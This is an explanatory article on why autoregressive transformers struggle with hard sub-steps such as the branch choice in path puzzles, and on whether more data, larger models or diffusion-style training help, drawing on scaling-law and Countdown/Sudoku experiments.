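# Can more data and larger models teach autoregressive transformers the hard steps of a task?

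## What is a hard sub-problem for a model that predicts one token at a time?

An autoregressive language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. Most chatbots run on such a model, usually a kind of neural network called a transformer. For years developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, but this seems not to help with some steps of some tasks. For example, in a route-finding puzzle where the correct turn depends on what lies several moves ahead, a transformer can learn to write a legal route and still choose the turn no better than a coin flip. Whether more data or a bigger model would fix this depends on what makes the step hard, and people use "hard" to mean several different things.

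### Tokens, loss and teacher forcing

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. In a puzzle made of numbers, a token is typically a number or a separator. The model reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again.

On paper this procedure rules nothing out. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into one factor per token, where the bar means "given":

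P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training needs a score for how badly the model predicts, and the usual score is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of ½ costs 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.6. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss for a whole sequence is just the token losses added up:

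loss = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In practice, programs divide the total loss by the number of tokens. With or without this division, each token counts once, whether its value is plainly visible or takes ten steps to work out. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the model a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

During this training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have got them wrong. Jurafsky and Martin give the standard name for this, teacher forcing. They compare pretraining to a parlour game that goes back to Claude Shannon, in which one player guesses a text word by word and the other supplies the right word after each miss, so that the next guess always starts from the true text. When people use the finished model, no one supplies the right word, and the model reads its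 own output instead.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that critics often conflate two phases of next-token prediction, training and inference. A common criticism is that small errors compound during inference. For example, a model that errs on 1% of tokens has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in a 200-token answer. This is a real problem, but the criticism assumes that the model predicts each token well. At a hard step, the model fails to predict one particular token even when all the preceding tokens are correct.

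### What grows when a model grows

A parameter is a single number inside the network that training adjusts. A transformer arranges its parameters in layers. Each layer takes one vector (a list of numbers) per token, mixes information between positions, and passes new vectors to the next layer. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers and yields one next-token prediction. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the vectors.

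A transformer's parameter count doesn't show how much of its size comes from depth and how much from width. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of three sizes for *Beyond Autoregression*: 6 million parameters (3 layers, width 384), 85 million (12 layers, width 768) and 303 million (24 layers, width 1,024). Each layer of this design has roughly 12 times the square of its width in parameters, so doubling the depth doubles the count, while doubling the width quadruples it. Only extra depth lets the model perform more sequential operations before it outputs a token. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking into the Future* that the number of these operations is the same for every token, even though some tokens need more computation than others.

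"More data" usually means more training examples. In the puzzle experiments one example is one puzzle together with its answer.

### A path puzzle, worked by hand

Here is a puzzle from the data of Ye and colleagues, with its edges shuffled afresh. The input lists the edges of a small graph in shuffled order, each edge an arrow from its first node to its second, and then names a start and a goal:

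5,3 / 2,0 / 4,1 / 11,5 / 6,2 / 10,4 / 0,11 / 8,2 / 1,9 / 2,10 — start 8, goal 3

The answer is the route, again as a list of edges: 8,2 / 2,0 / 0,11 / 11,5 / 5,3.

From 8 the only way on is to 2. At 2 the road forks. One branch runs 10, 4, 1, 9 and the other runs 0, 11, 5, 3. (The edge from 6 into 2 plays no part.) Leaving out the punctuation, the answer has ten tokens, and this is how a model could produce each of them under teacher forcing:

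| Edge | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 8,2 | Copy the start | Find the one edge that begins with 8 |
| 2,0 | Repeat the 2 | **Fork: the list has both 2,10 and 2,0** |
| 0,11 | Repeat the 0 | Find the one edge that begins with 0 |
| 11,5 | Repeat the 11 | Find the one edge that begins with 11 |
| 5,3 | Repeat the 5 | Find the one edge that begins with 5 |

Nine of the ten tokens need at most a scan of the input, but the fourth needs more than that. The node numbers and the order of the edges are random, and both branches have four nodes, so nothing near the fork shows whether 0 or 10 is correct. The model has to follow a branch to its end or work back from the goal, from 3 to 5 to 11 to 0. That takes three lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the model must complete all three before it writes the token.

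A model that has learned only to copy will put a probability of ½ on each of the two branches and choose correctly in half of all puzzles, or in 1/*d* of them if there are *d* branches. The small autoregressive model that Ye and colleagues trained scored between 47% and 52%, about chance, on all but the shortest distances.

This has little effect on the average loss. The loss is zero on nine tokens and 0.69 at the fork, an average of 0.07 per token. The same model gets 95% of its tokens right under teacher forcing, but half of its routes end in the wrong place. Even the wrong routes contain only edges from the list, since after writing 2,10 the model copies 10,4 / 4,1 / 1,9. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the one step that mattered. Ye and colleagues call each step that the model must get right a subgoal, and they call differences in difficulty between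 these steps subgoal imbalance. The token at the fork is a hard subgoal because nearby tokens do not determine it and finding it takes several steps of computation.

### Rare, serial, or short of signal

A step can be hard because the training data seldom contains it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) generated random graphs and found that nearly all could be solved by looking one or two steps ahead. Graphs that required looking further ahead were exponentially less likely. A model trained on such graphs rarely sees one that requires a deep search, however many graphs are in the training data.

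Rarity alone does not make a step hard. Suppose a novel introduces a character whose surname appears nowhere else in the training text. When the surname comes up again a page later, the model can easily predict it by copying it from the earlier page.

A step can also be hard because it takes many operations in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems inherently serial. Each operation needs the result of the one before it, so doing more work in parallel does not shorten the sequence. For example, answering "Who is the teacher of the father of A?" requires identifying the father first. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on questions that chain two, three or four such relationships, and found that the number of layers required grew in proportion to the length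 of the chain. The best models looked up one intermediate person after another in successive layers.

How serial a task is depends partly on the method used to solve it. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers that learned to search from every node at once and join the path segments they found, so the number of nodes they could reach grew exponentially with the number of layers.

Other steps occur in every training example and need few layers, but models still fail to learn them because getting the computation partly right doesn't make the answer more accurate. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The string 1011 has three, so the answer is no, and changing any single digit makes it yes. A rule that handles three of the four digits correctly and ignores the last is right half the time, which is no better than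 guessing. Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and there are hardly any in this task.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that transformers can represent parity yet fail to learn it in practice. As an explanation, they prove that, on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with some strings on which no single-digit change alters the answer. Parity has no such strings. The proof covers only networks that read a whole string and return one answer, and it requires one fixed set of weights to work for every length. Under those terms it excludes even the function that reports the first digit, so it should not be used to predict results on short strings.

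The fork in the path puzzle is common, since every puzzle has one, but it combines the other two kinds of difficulty. It needs three dependent lookups, and a model that gets only two right lands on an arbitrary node and gains nothing. More examples of the right kind should help with rarity, and more layers should help with a long chain of operations. It is much less clear that either helps with a step where training has no gradient to follow.

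### Representing a solution and finding it

By the chain rule, a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can fit any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, and they accept it. But it shows only that a suitable predictor exists, not that gradient descent will find it from random initial weights. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) mentions the possibility that a model is big enough for its task but its loss landscape, meaning the loss across all parameter settings, is too rugged for gradient descent to find the lowest point. Extra parameters let a network represent more functions, but they help it learn only if they also make the solution easier to reach.

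*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) distinguishes discovering a procedure through training from executing it once found. A model with 50% accuracy on the fork, which is chance, may lack the layers to carry out three lookups, or it may have the layers but not have learned to work backwards. Teacher forcing affects discovery because the correct tokens it reveals can let a model fit most of an answer by a shortcut.

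The difficulty also depends on where the computation takes place. In latent reasoning, the model does all three lookups inside the forward pass that produces the 0. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, it first writes the intermediate results as text: 3 from 5, 5 from 11, 11 from 0. Each of these is a simple copying step, and the model runs another forward pass for each new token. A limit on latent reasoning therefore does not necessarily apply to written reasoning.

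Experiments also differ in whether the model is pretrained. A model trained from scratch begins with random weights and sees only the puzzles, so it learns everything it can do from them. A pretrained model has already learned to predict a huge general corpus. Researchers then fine-tune it, meaning that they continue training it on the puzzles, or simply show it a few examples in the prompt. It may already have learned something useful, such as a way to look things up in a list. Pretrained models also tend to be far larger than the ones trained from scratch, so when a large pretrained model does better, its size, its earlier training, or both could be the reason.

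### Four steps ahead, or three, or five

Researchers count lookahead depth in different ways. Treated as a puzzle of its own, the fork above has start 2, goal 3 and two branches of four nodes. Saparov and colleagues count search steps from start to goal, which gives a lookahead of 4. Formally, they use the length of the correct path or of the longest competing path, whichever is shorter. Xu and colleagues count the nodes on a branch beyond the centre, which also gives 4. In their experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan include the centre node, which gives a path length of 5. Counting lookups back from the goal, much as Yao and colleagues count hops in a chain of facts, gives 3.

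This misleads most at small depths. Xu and colleagues leave out depth 2 because the answer there is the node next to the goal, which one lookup finds. Depth 3, the shallowest they test, takes two lookups. Ye and colleagues use a "planning distance" that runs from 0 to 5, and at 0 and 1 their models can copy the answer from the input.

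## Why would one expect more data and larger models to solve the hard steps?

Researchers have trained hundreds of language models and found that average loss falls so regularly with model size and amount of training text that they can roughly predict it before training a new model. They call this kind of regularity a scaling law. If more parameters and more text keep lowering the average loss, it is natural to expect that predictions of every kind of token will eventually improve, including the hard ones.

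### Scaling laws for the average loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers from scratch on web text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out those that turn tokens into vectors, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When only one of the two quantities held a model back, the loss followed a power law in that quantity:

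L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants (about 8.8 × 10¹³ and 5.4 × 10¹³). In a power law, multiplying N by a given factor multiplies the loss by the same amount whatever the starting value of N. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

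Kaplan and colleagues also found that, for a given number of parameters, the network's shape hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. A chain of dependent lookups needs layers, so the small effect of depth is a reason to doubt average loss as a guide to hard steps.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to all of them:

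L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which still can't always predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss of a network with only N parameters, even if it is trained as well as possible. The third is the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens.

For ten times the compute (the total arithmetic done in training), Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) later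 traced most of the disagreement to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count and to the small models they used.

The constants needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
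| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program stopped too early, and rounding in the printed paper made the fit even worse. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

As of 2026, average loss is still found to fall roughly as a power law towards a floor, provided that model size and data grow together, but the exact formula is less certain. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula errs by several percent when a model is large and its dataset small, or the reverse, because it treats the two as independent. They removed most of the error by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power. Long-range forecasts are less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*,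 searched for curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. For each set, they found curves whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

### How little one hard token weighs

These formulas describe the average loss over many tokens, not the loss on an individual token. The undecided fork in the path puzzle added 0.69 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), or about 0.07 per token over the ten-token answer. Such choices are presumably much rarer in ordinary text. If they make up one token in 10,000, they add 0.00007 nats to the average.

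With the corrected constants and Chinchilla's size and data, E contributes 1.82 nats to the loss and the other two terms about 0.08 each. Doubling both the parameters and the data would lower the loss by about 0.034 nats, which is 500 times the reduction from learning every one of those rare choices perfectly, so the loss curve would look the same whether the model learned all of them or none.

A network's loss could follow a scaling law even if this kind of network never learns to predict some predictable tokens, at any size or with any amount of data. The constant E in the law is the loss that remains when one extends the fitted curve to infinite model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of text, but it would also include any loss from those tokens.

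This is mainly a problem for anyone watching the loss, and less clearly a problem for training itself. Suppose the training data consist only of path puzzles. Once the model copies the nine easy tokens perfectly, they contribute no loss and almost no gradient, so only the fork is left to improve. In a general corpus, the model always has other tokens to improve on as well.

### Skills learned one at a time

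So the scaling laws need an account of what happens to individual skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known one. It assumes that a network learns discrete skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. It also assumes that the network learns the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which the skills are needed for prediction follow a power law. The scaling laws follow from these assumptions in a few steps.

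Rank the skills from most to least frequent, and suppose that each token depends on one skill. The share of tokens that depend on skill *k* is

pₖ = k^−(1+γ) / ζ(1+γ)

where γ is a positive number and ζ(1+γ) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Let a token cost *b* before the network learns the relevant skill and *a* afterwards. A network that has learned the first *n* skills still pays the higher price on all the others:

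Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

For large *n* one can replace the sum with an integral. The integral of k^−(1+γ) from *n* to infinity is n^−γ / γ, so

Lₙ − a ∝ n^−γ

What remains is to connect *n* with size and data. If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for n = N/C of them, and the loss above the floor is proportional to N^−γ. For data, suppose that the network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains D × pₖ examples of skill *k*, so the rarest skill it can teach is the one for which D × pₙ = τ. Solving for *n* gives

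n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+γ))

L − a ∝ D^−(γ/(1+γ))

The smooth curve is thus the sum of many small jumps. For a single skill, the theory predicts that a model will fail until it has enough parameters and enough examples, and then succeed. If τ were 1,000, a skill needed on one token in 10,000 would take 10 million tokens to learn, and one needed on one token in a billion would take a trillion. A skill ten times as rare takes ten times the data. It also takes about eight times the parameters, if γ is 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured on a family of public language models called Pythia. The theory is optimistic about scaling because it implies that a model with enough data and parameters can learn any skill.

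Some of the evidence supports the theory. Michaud and colleagues built a toy task from 500 parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law. In each problem, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. Simple networks (not transformers) learned each problem abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The time needed to learn a problem of frequency p scaled as p^−0.81 instead of the p^−1 that the theory requires, so a problem ten times as rare took between six and seven times as long.

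The exponents measured on real text fit the theory less well. The theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.348, for which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the fit gives 0.366. Michaud and colleagues, who wrote before that correction, judged the published exponents too messy to decide whether the theory fits.

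They also tracked the loss on single tokens across the Pythia models. On some tokens it fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on several skills at once, but concede that it may be simpler to suppose that much of the learning is gradual.

### Does frequency set the order?

This theory doesn't easily explain the fork in the path puzzle. Copying produces nine of the ten tokens in the answer and the fork determines the other, so if only frequency mattered, the fork should need about nine times as much data as copying. That seems far too little, given that the small model of Ye and colleagues was still at chance on the fork when training ended.

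Rarer tasks can take longer to learn, but the time need not grow in proportion to their rarity. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and began to improve quickly just as the network finished learning the common one. The paper attributes this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. In a simplified model of learning, plain gradient descent took time roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the task's frequency. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient makes equally large updates whatever the gradient's size. The common task therefore determines almost every update until the network has learned it, after which the rare task does. Adam, the optimizer in the parity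 experiment, falls between the two. This is encouraging for learning a rare step of a task, as long as that step still produces some gradient once the network has learned the common ones.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds difficulty to the formula. It derives a learning time proportional to κ/p, where p is again frequency and κ is how hard the skill is to acquire given what the network can already do. The paper's example is computing x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but fairly easy for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times.

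One study tested the idea on Boolean tasks in which some functions take the output of others as input. When the composed functions were only slightly more common in the training data than the simpler functions they were built from, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the composed functions were five times as common, networks mostly learned those first, apparently by a direct route that skipped the intermediate step. So the mix of data can affect both which solution a network finds and how soon it finds one.

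I would not rely too heavily on κ as an explanation, because it can account for any order of learning unless someone measures it independently. Minniti and colleagues try a rough proxy for κ in a small transformer that converts numerals into English number names, and the order of learning matches the prediction. They have not tested the proxy on ordinary language.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the order in which nine language models, of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, learned skills during their first trillion tokens of pretraining. They used 53 simple tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 combinations, such as doing that and then writing the result in capitals. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, where 1 would mean identical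 orders. They learned copying first, and mostly learned combinations after their parts. This fits the idea that skills build on one another, but simple operations are probably also more common in text, which could also explain the order. Accuracy on combinations that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout.

If skills depend on one another, the added data may need to include easier problems as well as more examples of the hard step. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports a synthetic task in which networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of problems to learn one narrow skill, because the easier problems taught them the simpler skills it required.

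### Progress that the loss does not show

A model that is stuck at chance may still be making progress. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition and finding shortest paths. On six of the tasks, the lowest loss they could reach stayed flat or fell slowly as they increased compute, and then dropped sharply.

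Probes, simple linear models that try to read a given quantity off the network's internal vectors, were used to see what happened while the loss was flat. On the addition task, for example, probes could read some of the carried digits before the loss began to drop. The finished network does use the carry, since deleting that information from a network that had learned 16-bit addition raised its loss from below 10⁻⁹ to 0.03, while deleting a random direction changed almost nothing.

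Naidu and colleagues kept increasing the compute for each task until at least one model solved it, so every plateau in their study was bound to end. Their results therefore don't show that a flat loss will always fall with more training. Many of the early features also faded again after the loss dropped, which makes it less certain that the final solution grew out of them. A model may be making progress while its loss is flat, but one can't tell from the loss curve alone.

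Conversely, a smooth loss curve can hide sudden progress. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose losses changed at the same time. The groups corresponded to digit positions. When the researchers also split each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved, they could identify a separate skill, carrying a digit, that the ordinary loss curves had hidden.

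### Are sudden abilities real?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called such abilities "emergent". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some jumps might be real.

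Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right independently with probability 0.8 scores 11%, and raising that probability to 0.95 raises the score to 60%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a hidden score rises steadily with scale and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. The recorded ability then jumps from 0 to 1 even though nothing inside the model has changed suddenly.

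Critics responded with continuous measures of their own. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer and with a squared-error score. Both measures still began to improve markedly once the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes that the jumps disappear under other metrics, citing modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as cases where they remain.

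Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest how both sides could be partly right. They trained transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which varied the initial weights and the order of the examples, and tested them on adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. The split remained under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. But the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump, a smooth rise or no gain at all, depending on the seeds.

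Models with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were. Runs began to succeed at three layers, but most succeeded only in much larger models. An ability can therefore become visible only at a size much larger than it needs.

For the path puzzle, scoring whole answers does little harm because the nine tokens other than the fork are nearly always right, so the score for the route is effectively the score for the fork. But accuracy at the fork also has a threshold. A model that gave the correct branch a probability of 0.51 in every puzzle, and always took the likelier branch, would be right 100% of the time, even though its loss would be 0.67, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. The loss on that token is therefore worth measuring as well as the accuracy.

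### What an experiment could find

If a hard token improves along with the others, its loss should fall a little with each increase in data or model size. One would expect this of a step that draws on many smaller skills. Averaging over seeds can produce the same gradual curve even when each run either succeeds or fails completely, so one needs to look at individual runs to tell the two cases apart.

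If the step is a single skill of the kind that Michaud and colleagues describe, its loss should stay at 0.69 until the amount of data or the number of parameters passes some threshold, then fall almost to zero. Making the step ten times as common in the training data should then shrink the required dataset by up to a factor of ten. If the model has too few layers, there should also be a threshold, but extra width alone would not get the model past it.

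Finally, the loss may stay at 0.69 at every scale tried. No experiment can show that it would stay there forever, since the plateaus in Naidu and colleagues' tasks looked as flat before they ended. A stronger test is to change the training data or objective while keeping the network the same size. If the network then learns the step, it was already large enough.

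## What happened when data, model size and training objective were varied on the same tasks?

Ye and colleagues varied data, model size and training objective on the path puzzle in 2024, then made similar comparisons on harder problems, including an arithmetic game and Sudoku. They attribute the results to subgoal imbalance. In their formulation, how hard a token is to learn depends on how the model splits up the probability of the whole sequence. Under a given split, some tokens may need far more data than others, or may be impossible to learn. A left-to-right model has to predict the fork from the tokens before it, but the same token might be easy under a different training objective.

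### Six distances, one small model

Each puzzle contains two chains of six nodes that cross at one shared node. One chain leads from the start to the goal, and the other is a distraction. The planning distance is the number of edges from the crossing to the goal. In the puzzle with start 8 and goal 3, the chains cross at node 2, so the planning distance is 4. (The stray edge from 6 into 2 is the beginning of the distracting chain.)

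At distance 0 the chains cross at the goal, and at distance 1 the correct choice is the goal itself, so copying is enough. Distance 2 takes one lookup, and each further unit of distance adds another.

Ye and colleagues trained a 3-layer autoregressive transformer with 6 million parameters from scratch on 50,000 puzzles of mixed distances, going through the whole set 200 times. They also trained a version that gave more weight to the tokens it predicted badly. Accuracy on new puzzles, in percent, was as follows:

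| Planning distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 46.9 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Extra weight on hard tokens | 100 | 100 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Accuracy fell from perfect to chance once the choice required a single lookup. Three layers should be enough for one lookup, so the network probably had the layers it needed at distance 2 but had not learned to use them.

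The second row tests whether the model fails at the fork because easy tokens dominate the average loss. The extra weight is α(1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and α and β are constants. With β = 1, a token at p = 0.5 gets fifty times as much extra weight as one at p = 0.99. The extra weight made no difference, which suggests that the fork's small share of the average loss was not what held the model back. A larger weight makes the token's gradient bigger but doesn't make its direction more useful.

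Writing the route backwards did not help either. The model that did this solved only distances 4 and 5, because a model starting from the goal also has to choose between paths at the crossing.

### More puzzles, then more parameters

To test the effect of data, Ye and colleagues kept the small network and looked for the smallest training set that brought accuracy at each distance above 90%. Distances 0 and 1 required 10,000 puzzles. Beyond that, the number of puzzles needed grew exponentially with distance.

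This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because only the number of examples changed. The small network was large enough for every distance it eventually solved, and it had failed earlier because it had too little data. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with distance, which makes long distances hard to reach by adding data.

To test the effect of size, Ye and colleagues held the data at 50,000 puzzles and trained models with 85 million, 303 million and 1.5 billion parameters. None solved the puzzles at every distance. The 303-million model has 24 layers, eight times as many as the small model, so a lack of layers is probably not the reason. The paper does not give these models' scores at each distance, so a larger model may, for example, have solved distance 2 and failed at the rest.

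They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, on the same puzzles, and it solved them at all six distances. LLaMA was pretrained as well as larger than the other models, so this result doesn't show that the threshold lies between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their use of LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, suggests that pretraining mattered, because most of the computation that solved the puzzles used weights set during pretraining.

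Two more runs would have helped separate the causes: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the puzzles from random weights, and a smaller pretrained model fine-tuned on them. The second would have taken little compute, because OpenAI had released a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. LLaMA's success is consistent with the limits Xu and colleagues later found in pretrained models, since a planning distance of 5 is short.

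The size test also provides little evidence about the effect of increasing parameters and data together. If 50,000 puzzles are too few for a model to learn the lookup, a larger network trained on the same puzzles may simply memorise them. Ye and colleagues report no run on the path puzzle that increased both.

### Countdown: a hard choice at the start

Experiments on Countdown, an arithmetic game, varied the data, model size and training objective. The player must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 97, 38, 3 and 17 and the target 14, one solution is 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 / 3 = 14. The model writes out these equations, so it can use the intermediate results, but it has to choose the first equation before it has any of them, and a bad first choice can put the target out of reach.

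The number of possibilities grows quickly. If one allows four operations on each pair of numbers, there are at most 48 sequences of equations for three numbers, 1,152 for four and 46,080 for five. Ye and colleagues trained on 500,000 problems for each version of the game and measured the share of test problems solved, in percent:

| Autoregressive model | Parameters | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
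|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6 million | 94.1 | 31.9 | 4.3 |
| From scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| From scratch | 303 million | 96.4 | 41.3 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 95.7 | 41.1 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |

With four numbers, increasing model size from 6 to 85 million parameters helped a good deal, but increasing it further to 303 million did not. LLaMA 7B, which had solved every path puzzle, did no better here than a model with less than a twentieth of its parameters and no pretraining, so its advantage on the path puzzle evidently didn't carry over to this game. One possible reason is that pretraining on text teaches a model to look things up in a list, which is most of the path puzzle, but gives it much less practice in searching through combinations of numbers.

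Doubling the data to a million problems raised the 303-million-parameter model from 41.3% to 53.3%, so the model had been short of data at this size. The higher score also beats LLaMA 13B. Ye and colleagues do not report the 85-million-parameter model on a million problems. It might have gained just as much from the added data, so it is unclear how much the larger model's extra parameters contributed.

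Another model in the comparison, Stream-of-Search, has 250 million parameters and was trained on written-out searches, including the dead ends. It reached 54.2% on four numbers. With five numbers, a written search could run to 60,000 tokens, so this kind of training takes a lot of compute.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The autoregressive model's mistakes on four numbers were oddly concentrated in the later equations. Ye and colleagues checked whether the two sides of each equation were equal, regardless of whether the equation was a sensible move. The error rate was 0.2% in the first equation, 7.2% in the second and 48.9% in the third.

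For example, given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, the model wrote 51−40=11, 16×4=64, 11+64=87. The last sum should be 75. A correct solution is 16/4=4, 40+51=91, 91−4=87. The model's first two equations were calculated correctly, but they left it with 11 and 64, which no single operation turns into 87. Ye and colleagues call this "the regretful compromise". They found that solutions often first went wrong in the first equation, two equations before the false sum.

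Teacher forcing is a plausible explanation. Every solution in the training data ends with the target, which is also in the prompt, so during training the model can always get the number after the last equals sign right by copying the target instead of doing the sum. Copying and doing the sum give different results only after the model has made a bad move of its own, and the training data contains no such cases.

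But copying can't be the whole explanation. Of eight failed solutions that Ye and colleagues print, three end with a false equation that gives the target, three end with a correct equation that misses it, and two end with a false equation that also misses it.

### Sudoku and satisfiability

For Sudoku, Ye and colleagues wrote each grid as a string of 81 digits, with 0 for an empty cell, and trained on 100,000 puzzles. The model had to write the completed grid row by row. Their autoregressive model solved 20.7% of the test puzzles, and LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. The first cells are often the worst place to start, because their values may depend on cells much further down the grid.

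The last task was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. The problems had 5, 7 or 9 variables, with the number of clauses chosen to make random problems hardest. The autoregressive model did almost as well as the alternative described next when there were 5 variables, but fell further behind with 7 and 9.

### Training on partly hidden answers

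The alternative is a discrete diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden tokens. Ye and colleagues used the same transformer sizes for it, but changed what the model sees and predicts. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a puzzle with its answer and leave the puzzle itself intact.
2. Pick a noise level at random, from almost nothing hidden to everything hidden, and replace that share of the answer's tokens with a mask symbol.
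3. Have the model predict all the hidden tokens at once, using the visible tokens on both sides of each gap.
4. Add up the cross-entropy loss on the hidden tokens, and adjust the parameters to lower it.

Generation starts with every answer token hidden. In each round, the model predicts all the hidden tokens, and the program keeps the most confident predictions and hides the rest again. The path puzzle takes 20 rounds, about as many forward passes as an autoregressive model needs for the 21-token answer (counting punctuation).

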